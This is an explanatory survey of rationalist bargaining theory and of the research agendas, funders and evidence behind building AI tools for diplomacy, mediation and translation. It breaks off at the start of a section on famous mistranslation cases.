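# Research agendas for building AI tools that improve international bargaining

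## Why states miss deals that would benefit both, and what a tool could change

In international bargaining, governments settle disputes and divide costs and benefits by agreement, on subjects such as borders, arms limits, trade, emissions and vaccines. Talks often fail, sometimes even when a deal would have left both sides better off. Several research groups propose building artificial intelligence (AI) tools to make such failures rarer. These tools would translate, help delegations prepare, mediate, and search for settlements. The groups want governments to have and trust them before a crisis makes them urgent.

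*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists disarmament, climate change and pandemic preparedness among the cooperation problems with trillions of dollars or millions of lives at stake. AI is already used in foreign-policy work (Pozniak and Sania, 2026, *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*), though many of the first uses look administrative.

What a tool can do depends on why the talks are failing. A better translation tool, for example, won't solve the problem if neither side can rely on the other's promises.

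### What each side would settle for

Formal research on war generally treats it as a breakdown in bargaining, and much of that work builds on Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon set out to explain why states fight when a deal would leave both sides better off. War costs each side money and lives, and they could have avoided those losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence the fighting eventually produces.

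A side's *disagreement outcome* is what it gets if the talks produce no deal. In this case that is war, but in others it might be sanctions or a continued arms race. A side's *reservation point* is the worst deal it would still prefer to its disagreement outcome. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that every side prefers to its disagreement outcome. The *joint gain* is a deal's total benefit to the negotiating sides, compared with no deal or a worse deal.

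Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and A would win with probability 0.6. War would do damage worth 0.1 to A and 0.15 to B. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, so A accepts any share from 0.5 up. For B, fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so B will let A have any share up to 0.75. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better for both than war.

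That range is 0.25 wide, which is the sum of the two sides' costs of war. In Fearon's notation, it runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the costs to each side. A higher *p* shifts the range in A's favour but does not change its width, so as long as fighting costs something, there are deals that both sides prefer to war.

The joint gain is also 0.25, since the two sides together get 0.75 from war and 1 from peace. Every split in the range yields the same joint gain. If A gets 0.6 of the territory, A is 0.1 better off than under war and B is 0.15 better off. If A gets 0.74, it takes nearly all of the gain. Pushing the split from 0.6 to 0.74 is *surplus capture*, which means raising one side's share of a deal without raising the joint gain. The range isn't necessarily fair either, since A gets more because it could take more in a war.

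Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, none of them very strong. First, the states recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, their leaders do not prefer risk, so they like half the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. Third, the prize can be divided in any proportion. Fearon also treats each state as a single actor that bears the costs of its own wars, but real leaders often don't bear them. If the leaders of A and B felt none of the costs that their soldiers and citizens bear, the range in the example would shrink to the single point 0.6. Fearon thinks this matters a good deal in practice but leaves it out of his model, and a negotiating tool would not change who bears the costs of a war.

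### Secrets, and reasons to lie about them

Two states can miss deals that would benefit both if their estimates of strength differ enough. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 0.4. A insists on at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.55, so they can't agree. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 0.4) exceeds the combined costs of war (0.25).

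Honestly exchanging *private information* would solve this, meaning what one side knows about its strength, costs or priorities and the other does not. But each side also wants favorable terms, which gives it a motive to misrepresent what it knows. In Fearon's account, Russian leaders in 1904 were nearly certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Announcing this would not have helped, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled the plan.

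Secrets about willingness to fight have the same effect. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, give a small example. War costs A 0.1 and costs B either 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, and only B knows which. If A's chance of winning is 0.4, A can safely demand 0.5, which B will accept in either case. A can also demand 0.9, which B will accept only if its costs are high. If they are low, the result is a war worth 0.3 to A, so this demand yields 0.6 on average. Because that is more than 0.5, A demands 0.9 and accepts an even chance of war.

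B cannot credibly tell A whether its costs are high or low. If its costs are high and it admits this, A demands 0.9 and B keeps 0.1. If it instead claims low costs and A believes it, B keeps 0.5. A high-cost B would therefore always claim low costs, and A, knowing this, learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves a general version of this result for his own game, showing that as long as A does not choose its demand at random, costless announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

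In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A better channel of communication, such as a flawless translation, would not have made the warning more believable. To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffing state would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops or tying its reputation to the threat, and such steps can themselves raise the risk of war.

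A tool could still help, because not all disagreement comes from secrets. Two staffs with the same facts can reach different conclusions because war is complicated and people analyse it badly. Fearon suspects that these differences in analysis may matter more than secrets about military strength. He knew of no clear case in an international crisis where leaders lowered their own estimate of victory because the other side refused to back down. If he is right, software that makes a delegation test its estimates, or work through the crisis from the other capital's point of view, would target a real cause of disagreement. This case for software is an inference from Fearon's remark, and he did not test it.

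A mediator who hears both sides in confidence might do more, though the theory is divided. Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator who knows only what the parties say cannot improve on direct talks when the secret concerns costs or resolve. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) find that in a case with weak and strong players, a mediator can improve on direct talks by keeping one side's weakness from a strong opponent.

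### Promises that nobody can enforce

Better information does not always lead to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were deeply unsure of Hitler's aims, and they made larger and larger concessions while they found out. By the summer of 1939, they had learned enough to know that they would rather fight than meet his demands. Powell makes a similar point about civil wars. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. By then the fighters usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve, so hidden information can hardly explain why they keep fighting.

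Such cases may involve a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because a side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Fearon describes three forms, all of which can occur even when the sides understand each other perfectly.

Surprise attack is the simplest case. Suppose the costs of war are the same as before, but A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. A surprise attack is then worth 0.65 to A, so A keeps the peace only if its share is at least 0.65. B can get 0.4 by striking first, so it keeps the peace only if A's share is at most 0.6. Both would still rather divide the territory than fight, but under any division at least one of them would gain by attacking first. Fearon doubts that this alone has started many wars. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of acceptable divisions and make every other problem harder to solve.

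He thinks a shift in power over time is probably the more common problem. Suppose the prize is a yearly income and each year counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, so this year makes up a tenth of the total value. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and 0.95 from next year on, and war costs the same fractions of the total as in the first example. If B fights now, it has a 0.4 chance of winning, which is worth 0.25 after the costs of war. If B waits, A can give it at most all of this year's income, worth 0.1. From next year, A could get 0.85 of the remaining value by fighting and will not accept less, so B can get at most 0.15 of the remaining nine tenths, or 0.135. Waiting is worth at most 0.235 to B, less than fighting now, so B attacks.

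Both states would be better off with a permanent 60–40 split, but B would be foolish to rely on A's promise to keep to one. Fearon stresses that B attacks less because it fears a later invasion than because of the peace it would have to accept once A is strong. Powell generalizes this, arguing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the sides save by not fighting.

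In Fearon's remaining case, the concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. War followed, though both sides clearly wished to avoid it.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to AI. It claims that both of Fearon's main causes, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to developing artificial superintelligence.

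Software could search for terms that change the incentives, which neither a better translator nor a mediator passing on sincere assurances would do. Fearon notes that the territorial problem arises only if land cannot change hands in pieces small enough to shift the odds gradually, so staged transfers are worth examining. He also notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. Someone would still have to carry out the terms, and verification by inspectors or sensors may help where a side could cheat in secret, but not in the example above, where A would make its new demands openly.

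### Issues that do not divide

Some disputes seem to allow only two outcomes. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and a throne is hard to share. If no available outcome falls inside the bargaining range, war could be rational for that reason alone.

Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much. Most disputes have many parts, and states can offer money or concessions on other matters. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

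Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate cause at all. If the territory in the original example had to go whole to one side, A and B could draw lots, with a 0.6 chance for A. The draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 from war. Both would do better than in war because the draw has the same odds without the destruction. But the loser would still have an army and a reason to refuse the result, so the obstacle is again a commitment problem.

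Software can look for side payments, links to other disputes, shared arrangements or ways of taking turns in office, and it may find an option that tired negotiators overlooked. But it cannot make a lottery binding, or make a compromise over a throne or a holy place politically acceptable at home. Fearon thinks domestic politics is usually what makes such issues indivisible.

### Too many packages, too little time

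Fearon's model has one prize and two rational actors with all the time they need. Real talks have dozens of issues, so deals can differ in their total value as well as in who gets what. Suppose state A values fishing rights at 0.8 and a border road at 0.2, while state B's values are the reverse. If they split both issues equally, each gets 0.5, but if A gets the fishing rights and B gets the road, each gets 0.8.

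Finding such trades gets hard quickly. Ten issues with five options each make almost ten million packages, and each additional party adds a reservation point that the deal has to satisfy. Computers are good at this sort of search, but it is hard to specify the priorities they need as inputs. Pozniak and Sania point out that a government rarely pursues one measurable goal and may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at once. How much of one goal it would give up for another is a political decision that a tool can lay out but can't make.

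States can also miss deals because events move too quickly. In 1914 the British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then diplomatic and military moves had made it harder for Austria and Germany to back down. A tool that drafts and checks proposals in minutes could give a delegation more time in such a crisis, though it would not slow a mobilisation.

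States can also miss a deal because one side misunderstands the other's offer. Translation does fix this, provided both sides would want the deal once they understood it. Fearon mentions a standoff in which neither state wants to attack unless it expects the other to, which he says "would seem easily resolved by communication".

### The vote at home

A negotiator who reaches a deal abroad still has to get it accepted at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes this as a two-level game. At Level I, governments bargain with each other. At Level II, each government's constituents decide whether to ratify the result, either by a formal vote or informally, as when trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme. A government's *win-set* is the set of agreements its constituents would ratify, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

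In the territory example, A's government would accept 0.5, but suppose its parliament will ratify nothing below 0.6. The range of possible deals shrinks from 0.5–0.75 to 0.6–0.75, which helps A's negotiator because it rules out only the deals that are worst for A. If parliament holds out for 0.8, no deal is possible. Putnam likewise argues that a small win-set, the set of deals that could be ratified at home, is a bargaining advantage until it is so small that it causes deadlock. American negotiators used this advantage in the Panama Canal talks, warning the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. In the long talks over the Falklands before the 1982 war, one capital or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons.

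Leaders can also promise in good faith and then fail to deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change.

Domestic division can also help a deal. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of national output, the United States agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan agreed to make new efforts towards 7 percent growth. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy but was losing the argument at home. The package gave each faction something to bargain with, such as export jobs that only growth abroad could supply. The governments carried out almost all of the package.

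Software might be good at finding deals like the one at Bonn. It would have to represent factions as well as governments, and look for packages that could pass in every country. It cannot supply votes that a package lacks. It also cannot determine whether a parliament is as stubborn as its country's negotiator says, because that information is private and the negotiator has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

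### Four kinds of tool

A *translation tool* conveys meaning from one language, and perhaps one diplomatic culture, to another. It directly addresses only one of these causes, misunderstanding. Dafoe and colleagues count language translation among the tools that AI research already makes possible. They treat understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as separate needs, so a gain in one need not bring gains in the others.

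A *preparation tool* helps one side before and between sessions by doing research, drafting text or simulating the counterpart. It addresses haste, poor analysis and misreadings of domestic politics. Some indirect evidence suggests that knowing the parties well helps. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) used peace agreements from 1989 to 2005 and found that outside mediators' diplomatic knowledge of the disputants mattered significantly for success. Those mediators were people with human sources, so the result doesn't show that software can supply the same knowledge.

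A *mediation tool* communicates with all sides and proposes common ground or next steps. It is especially promising because the parties can tell it things privately, including things they have not yet fully worked out. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, gradually helping each discover what a settlement is worth to it. This procedure always allows an efficient settlement, which a one-shot version cannot guarantee.

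A *settlement-design tool* searches for packages of terms across several issues and compares their value to each side. It suits disputes that have many issues, stakes that seem impossible to divide, and a difficult ratification process. Of the four tools, it is the most likely to find terms under which a shift in power does less harm. It also depends the most on what the parties report about their priorities, which they have the same reasons to distort as they have to bluff in negotiations.

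## Who proposes building these tools, and what each agenda asks for

Most of the proposals come from AI researchers who study cooperation and from groups worried about the effects of advanced AI, with fewer from scholars of diplomacy. They agree that AI could find deals that negotiators now miss, but differ on who should have the tools. Little of the money in their published grants goes to tools for international negotiators.

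### A research field for cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Dafoe was at Oxford, and most of the others worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted a new research field, cooperative AI, more than any particular product. They argued that AI research had put too much effort into games like chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Among the citations to multi-agent research they examined, about 10 to 15 percent in machine learning went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics. In most disputes between states, both sides have something to gain, and a system trained only on chess doesn't learn how to find those gains.

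They sort the abilities that cooperation requires into four groups, which they illustrate with small games.

*Understanding* means predicting what others will do, often by knowing what they want. Suppose two researchers each get a payoff of 1 if they work together on problem C. The first would be just as happy working together on D, but the second prefers C. If the first doesn't know this and picks D while the second picks C, they get 0 and 0.5 respectively.

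*Communication* helps when the players know the payoffs but not each other's plans. For example, suppose two hunters each get 1 if they both hunt a stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2. A hunter who hunts hares gets 0 whatever the other does. If one says "stag" and the other understands, both can hunt the stag, because neither would gain by lying.

*Commitment* matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so talking doesn't help. But when one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

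*Institutions* are sets of rules that structure behaviour, and they can change the game. If two players expect to meet repeatedly, defecting today can lose them cooperation later. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

Pandemic preparedness needs all four. Governments have to agree on a fair enough split of the costs, report outbreaks honestly, and keep their promises to share supplies even when a crisis tempts them to hoard. They also need global bodies that can manage all this. Dafoe and colleagues used global problems like this one to show how valuable better cooperation could eventually be, but did not expect them to be the field's immediate focus.

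In the same year, Clifton wrote a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how advanced AI could lead to severe conflict. The agenda is mainly about bargaining between powerful future AI systems, but Clifton notes that bargaining could fail in the same ways between people who rely on narrower AI tools. The agenda borrows directly from Fearon and Powell. One example resembles Powell's lottery for a disputed territory, except that a war simulator trusted by both countries makes the draw. The simulator would also settle any disagreement over the odds.

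### What the Cooperative AI Foundation will pay for

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, funds research in the field that Dafoe and colleagues proposed. In *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, it invites proposals for AI that improves group decisions among people with conflicting interests, or improves the collective outcomes of negotiation and conflict resolution. It would also fund AI that helps design institutions for cooperation.

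The main rule is that the AI must directly address the problem's *mixed motives*, meaning that the parties' interests partly coincide and partly clash. This excludes most uses of text summarisation, image analysis, general data analysis and chatbots. The foundation warns applicants about the rule because it receives many proposals that don't meet it.

The stakes must also be high, as in armed conflict, climate change, large democratic systems and the design of institutions for a society full of AI agents. Work on social media, self-driving cars or company efficiency qualifies only if the applicant uses it to test something more general. The foundation is very unlikely to fund work with significant commercial value, since a company would probably do it anyway. Applicants should state what they consider a beneficial outcome, and the foundation suggests comparing the results with what people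 achieve on their own. It strongly encourages applicants to involve experts and intended users when drafting the proposal.

On a plain reading of these rules, a system that condenses ten years of diplomatic cables for a delegation would not qualify. A better interpreter probably wouldn't either, because it does nothing about the conflict of interest. A simulator that lets one delegation rehearse against its counterpart is harder to classify. It addresses the conflict directly, but the foundation asks for better *collective* outcomes, so a tool that only won its owner a larger share should not qualify. A mediation tool for ceasefire talks would clearly qualify.

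The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, a call that has since closed, describes the foundation's focus as "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI". Research on how people could cooperate to build AI is not necessarily in scope. A tool that helps governments negotiate a treaty about AI presumably is, because it uses AI to help them cooperate.

Human cooperation was one of several areas in that call, but the foundation gave priority to two others, both about measuring how AI systems cooperate. Its previous grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

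One Cooperative AI Foundation grant, which comes very close to international bargaining, gives Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard $213,707 from 2024 to 2027 for AI that supports negotiators in humanitarian crises. The project starts from coalition-building games, which are mathematical models of which parties will team up. These models are usually used to find the best coalition, and they largely leave out how coalitions form over repeated rounds and how humanitarian goals compete. The Harvard team wants to add both. One part of its system will learn coalition strategies by trial and error, while a language model extracts the key facts from messy case files. This extraction is much like summarisation, but it supports a method that deals with the parties' conflicting aims. The team plans to test the system with lay users in invented scenarios and with frontline negotiators.

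That grant is the only one of the 17 on the foundation's December 2024 and July 2025 lists that funds a tool to help human negotiators. Most of the 17 pay for research on how AI agents behave towards each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $450,000, more than twice as much as that grant, to a project on cooperation and negotiation in language models. The project's researchers, at the University of Washington and Berkeley, are building a benchmark for how well models negotiate, deceive and model other agents in conversation with people. The results might help a foreign ministry decide which model to trust, but it would still have to build the tool.

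### Tools for the arrival of advanced AI

Forethought, a research organisation, wants bargaining tools because it expects AI itself to create dangerous disputes. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. They think some uses of AI, such as forecasting, safety research and help with coordination, could reduce that risk.

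They list three kinds of coordination tool. Automated negotiation would help when time is short, there are many parties, or the parties can't share information openly. Treaty verification could use AI arms inspectors that states trust not to leak secrets, and very reliable systems might enforce some terms. *Structured transparency*, which is tightly controlled sharing of information, could for example show that nobody is building a certain weapon, without exposing everything else they do. One deal they have in mind is an agreement between AI laboratories or nations not to race each other.

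They mostly ask for people to work on such applications. They think around 30 percent of those working on existential risk should already be making them a focus, and that the share could reasonably pass half later. These figures cover all the applications they recommend, including automated safety research, so the share for negotiation would be much smaller.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is more cautious in its profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It says that only a handful of projects are building tools of this kind and that it would like perhaps a few hundred more people to join them. It ranks the area below its top priorities, partly because companies may build some of the tools anyway and partly because it is unclear which work will prove useful. The profile draws extensively on Forethought's article, and Vaintrob gave input on the profile, so it is not really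 an independent opinion. For project ideas, 80,000 Hours recommends the examples that the Future of Life Foundation listed for a fellowship, which has closed to applications.

In 2026 Forethought went into more detail. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six technologies, running roughly from the most to the least achievable with present models:

1. *Fast facilitation* gathers the views of a group and drafts decisions that everyone can live with.
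2. *Automated negotiation* lets AI delegates, which are agents that each act for one party, bargain through a neutral mediator.
3. *Arbitration* by AI settles disputes cheaply and quickly.
4. *Background networking* finds people who would gain from dealing with each other.
5. *Structured transparency for democratic oversight* lets citizens check on their institutions without exposing sensitive information.
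6. *Confidential monitoring and verification* checks that parties are keeping a deal without revealing their secrets to each other.

Forethought also sketches two supporting technologies, AI delegates and "charter tech". Charter tech would help people see how a governance decision will affect later coordination. Forethought calls the collection "defense-favoured" because it wants to speed up only the versions that do more to protect people than to harm them.

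Rival states that suspect each other of cheating need the last technology in this ranking most, and Forethought considers it the hardest. Automated negotiation ranks second, but Forethought thinks the security needed for high-stakes use is not possible today, so a version that a foreign ministry could use may be further away than the ranking suggests.

The suggested first projects are small. A developer might build a delegate to bargain with friends, or run a pilot in an office to settle the thermostat setting. An arbitration firm could have an AI system reach its own ruling alongside the human arbitrator, whose ruling would stand. Forethought sees low-stakes uses as a good training ground, which seems right for finding bugs and learning what users will tolerate. But colleagues who disagree about the temperature have little reason to lie to a mediator, and they can't go to war over it. A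 foreign ministry would learn very little from a successful office pilot about how the tool would handle a government that is bluffing about its willingness to fight.

### Projects that start from diplomacy

The *Computational Statecraft* project (formerly Move37) at Harvard's Belfer Center works on AI for negotiation, diplomacy and conflict management. Its staff want to combine language models with numerical simulators and agent-based models, which simulate many actors responding to one another. For example, a language model might draft versions of a sanctions deal while a simulator estimates how each would affect trade. The project also plans guidelines for institutions and recommendations on process. A ministry with a good model will need these to decide who may use it and what information they may give it.

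The team works with diplomats, scholars and engineers. Its members include Pozniak and Sania, who wrote *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, also works on AI for diplomacy.

The Belfer Center says it aims to augment what people can do in fields it regards as deeply human. Forethought is more willing to let software do the bargaining. In its sketch, an AI delegate learns what its principal wants, negotiates, and returns with a proposal and an explanation of why getting more would be difficult. The principal still decides, but may be absent for most of the talks. A government could fit the Belfer Center's kind of tool into an existing delegation, while Forethought's would change who does the negotiating.

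### Money on offer in 2026

Three relevant calls for proposals closed between August and October 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation ran one with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google.org and the British research funder ARIA. It funds research on what happens when many AI agents with different owners deal with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the terms and lists the agendas of Clifton and of Dafoe and colleagues among the earlier work behind the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists test environments, the science of agent networks, oversight, and infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment as the four priority areas, and does not include tools for human negotiators among them.

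The Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* comes closer, with example projects that include AI tools to improve collective deliberation, decision-making or cooperation. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call in collaboration with Macroscopic Ventures, is about what countries such as Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Singapore can do to make AI development safer. One of its themes is helping the great powers coordinate.

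| Call | Money | Closed in 2026 | Nearest fit for a bargaining tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Up to $10 million in total, up to $1 million per project | 8 August | Test environments for AI delegates, or ways for them to make commitments |
| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million in total, mostly $100,000 to $2 million per grant | 23 October | Support for great-power coordination, or for middle powers as neutral verifiers |
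| Foresight Institute | Typically $30,000 to $100,000 per grant | 31 October | Tools for group deliberation and cooperation |

The joint fund will matter more for diplomacy if governments start to negotiate through AI delegates. Research on how agents establish their identity and make commitments would then be relevant to the problem of unenforceable promises. As long as people do the negotiating, most of the fund's money will do little to help them directly.

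The funding conditions also affect who can build what. Companies can join projects under the joint fund but can't lead them, and the fund excludes research that advocates a specific policy or law. The Foresight Institute accepts companies that can explain why they need a grant, but it requires every recipient to publish code, data and outputs. A university could probably accept that requirement. A foreign ministry could not publish a tool that contained its own reservation points, so it would have to keep its data separate from the funded work. Open code is useful in bargaining, though, because the other side can inspect it. Foresight also judges proposals by how much they reduce existential risk from AI, so a team working on fishing rights would have a hard time making its case.

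### Whose tool, and for which talks

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the *individual perspective*, in which the aim is to achieve one party's goals in a cooperative setting, from the *planner perspective*, in which the aim is the welfare of everyone involved. Preparation tools fit the individual perspective, while mediation tools and the foundation's demand for better collective outcomes fit the planner perspective.

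Forethought's design for automated negotiation combines the two. Each party has a delegate trained to get good results for that party, and the delegates talk through a mediator trained to find fair deals for everyone. This seems sensible, but it works best if the delegates are about equally good. Friends can meet that condition by using the same app, but a great power and a small state are unlikely to have the same model and computing budget.

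The funders also differ on how far ahead to look. The Cooperative AI Foundation is wary of research that depends on features of current systems that later ones will probably lose, while Foresight prefers projects with concrete results in one to three years. A drafting aid fitted to one of today's language models might therefore appeal to Foresight but not to the foundation. A new measure of whether a mediator's proposals leave both sides better off has a fair chance of funding from either, because it would still be useful when the models change.

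Much of the practical experience so far comes from tools for citizens. *Supercooperation*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a workshop on AI and democracy that the foundation and the Foresight Institute hosted in Seoul in July 2026. One example was a chatbot from Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. The chatbot interviews citizens about a problem and drafts a policy proposal, which goes to the party only if the citizen confirms that the summary is right. Another example was Habermolt, a debate system built by two developers in Singapore. It gives each user an agent that argues for the user's views in online deliberations, and the user can read and correct what the agent said.

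Unlike most of the proposals for diplomacy, these projects already have users. They also deal with easier problems. Many of Team Mirai's bills are small and uncontroversial, and on divisive issues the party takes no position and holds a direct vote. Governments at war over a border can't set the divisive issue aside, because the border is what they need to negotiate. Participants at the workshop noted that AI becomes less useful when people want opposing things.

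At the end of the workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements about the field. They agreed most widely with the prediction that most of today's AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives.

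## Translation and cross-cultural interpretation in diplomacy

International organisations already use machine translation, so there is more evidence about it than about the other tools. Its value to diplomats depends on how accurate it is and on how often talks have failed over a misunderstood word.

### From speech to text and back

A text translation system is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, including many existing translations. It translates a passage one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation. This works well for ordinary prose but less well for rare names and odd phrasings, where the likely word is often wrong.

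Most interpreting products turn speech into text, translate the text, and read the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. Mistakes in the transcript carry through to the later steps, and the translation step can't use the speaker's tone of voice because it has only the transcript. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) reports that systems that skip the transcript are now reaching the market.

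Interpreters at the World Health Organization (WHO) tested Wordly, a three-step AI interpretation product, because colleagues wanted a cheaper option for meetings with tight budgets. WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) covers 18 speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly, each interpreted into five other languages. Graders rated every sentence or two as good, poor or unacceptable. The average score was 46 percent, below the pass mark of 75 percent, and only one of the 90 interpretations passed. All 90 contained at least one error that the graders thought could embarrass a speaker or cause diplomatic trouble.

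Some of the errors were silly, such as "the brunette Russel" for Brunei Darussalam, but others were more serious. When Spain's delegate mentioned terrorist attacks by Hamas, the transcript attributed them to the United States, and the Arabic audio contained a meaningless word. A fall in maternal mortality "by about 70%" became a fall "to about 70%" in French and Russian. In a treaty covering 1,000 warheads, the same error would turn a cut that leaves about 300 into one that leaves about 700.

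WHO's interpreters had an obvious interest in the result, and they didn't score human colleagues on the same speeches. Ding made that comparison, using the same two expert raters for humans and machines. In February 2026, five commercial systems and 26 human interpreters worked from English into Chinese on a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and on an unscripted interview with the head of an AI company. The best system conveyed the meaning of the prepared speech about as well as the better humans, but no system came close to the stronger humans on the interview.

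The human interpreters had no preparation materials and used speech recognition for about half of their renditions, so their working conditions differed somewhat from those of a professional at a summit. Still, the difference between scripted and unscripted speech matters a lot for diplomacy, because delegates read prepared statements in plenary sessions but do much of their bargaining without a script.

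Human interpreters and AI systems also make different kinds of errors. Ioannidis's *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* compared Greek versions of three European Parliament speeches. According to Ding's summary, the human interpreter made 49 errors and the AI system 28, but their rates of major errors were similar, at 1.9 per thousand words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI system. The interpreter's major errors were mostly omissions, while the AI system's changed the speaker's stance or garbled references to institutions, errors that listeners are less likely to notice. The AI system had an advantage because it worked from a written transcript.

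Text translation is further along. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the report of an annual competition, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", and treaties would be a harder test.

### What organisations use and forbid

WHO allows AI interpretation only in internal staff meetings, and recommends that someone who understands the languages be in the room. For written translation, the *Internal facing* guidance forbids staff to use tools outside WHO's enterprise agreement for governing-body documents, official communications and publications unless WHO's translators review and approve the result. The *External facing* guidance requires the same review even for tools covered by the agreement.

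Other international institutions are adopting AI translation faster. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, plans to translate mainly by having people correct machine-written drafts in all four of its official languages, according to Slator's *INTERPOL Seeks Global Language Services Head to Lead AI Transition*. The European Commission is developing a language model for all 24 official EU languages and building AI tools into its translators' work, according to its *International cooperation in language services* (2026). Part of the pressure is financial. In early 2025, the UN's Geneva office could not hire outside interpreters because of budget cuts, according to Slator's *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility*, and some meetings had incomplete language coverage.

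A foreign ministry would be wise to start from WHO's rules and tighten them. WHO is mostly concerned with embarrassment and miscommunication, but a ministry's drafts can also reveal its reservation point.

### What a diplomatic translation has to keep

The clarity and naturalness that make a translation good in most writing can be faults in diplomacy. Negotiators sometimes agree on a vague phrase because neither side could accept a precise one, and a translator who makes it precise reopens the dispute. A minister who says that a proposal "deserves careful study" may be turning it down. The translation should keep the polite wording, and any guess about what the minister meant belongs in a separate note. Some words have legal consequences, so "shall" and "should" can't be swapped for style.

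Many treaties have more than one authentic text. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), each authenticated language version has equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one of them prevails. Interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in every version. If a comparison turns up a difference, they first try to resolve it by reading the terms in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning, their context and the treaty's purpose, and by consulting the drafting history where needed. If the difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose. A translator's choice of word therefore becomes part of the law once the parties authenticate the text.

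### Three famous cases

In July 1945, the Allies demanded Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration. Japan's prime minister, Suzuki, responded with the word *mokusatsu*, roughly "kill with silence". The theory that this word was mistranslated goes back to a 1950 article by Kazuo Kawai, a lecturer at Stanford, according to *Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a page from the University of Texas Permian Basin. Kawai suggested that the right translation was "withhold comment", and that using it might have prevented the atomic bombings.

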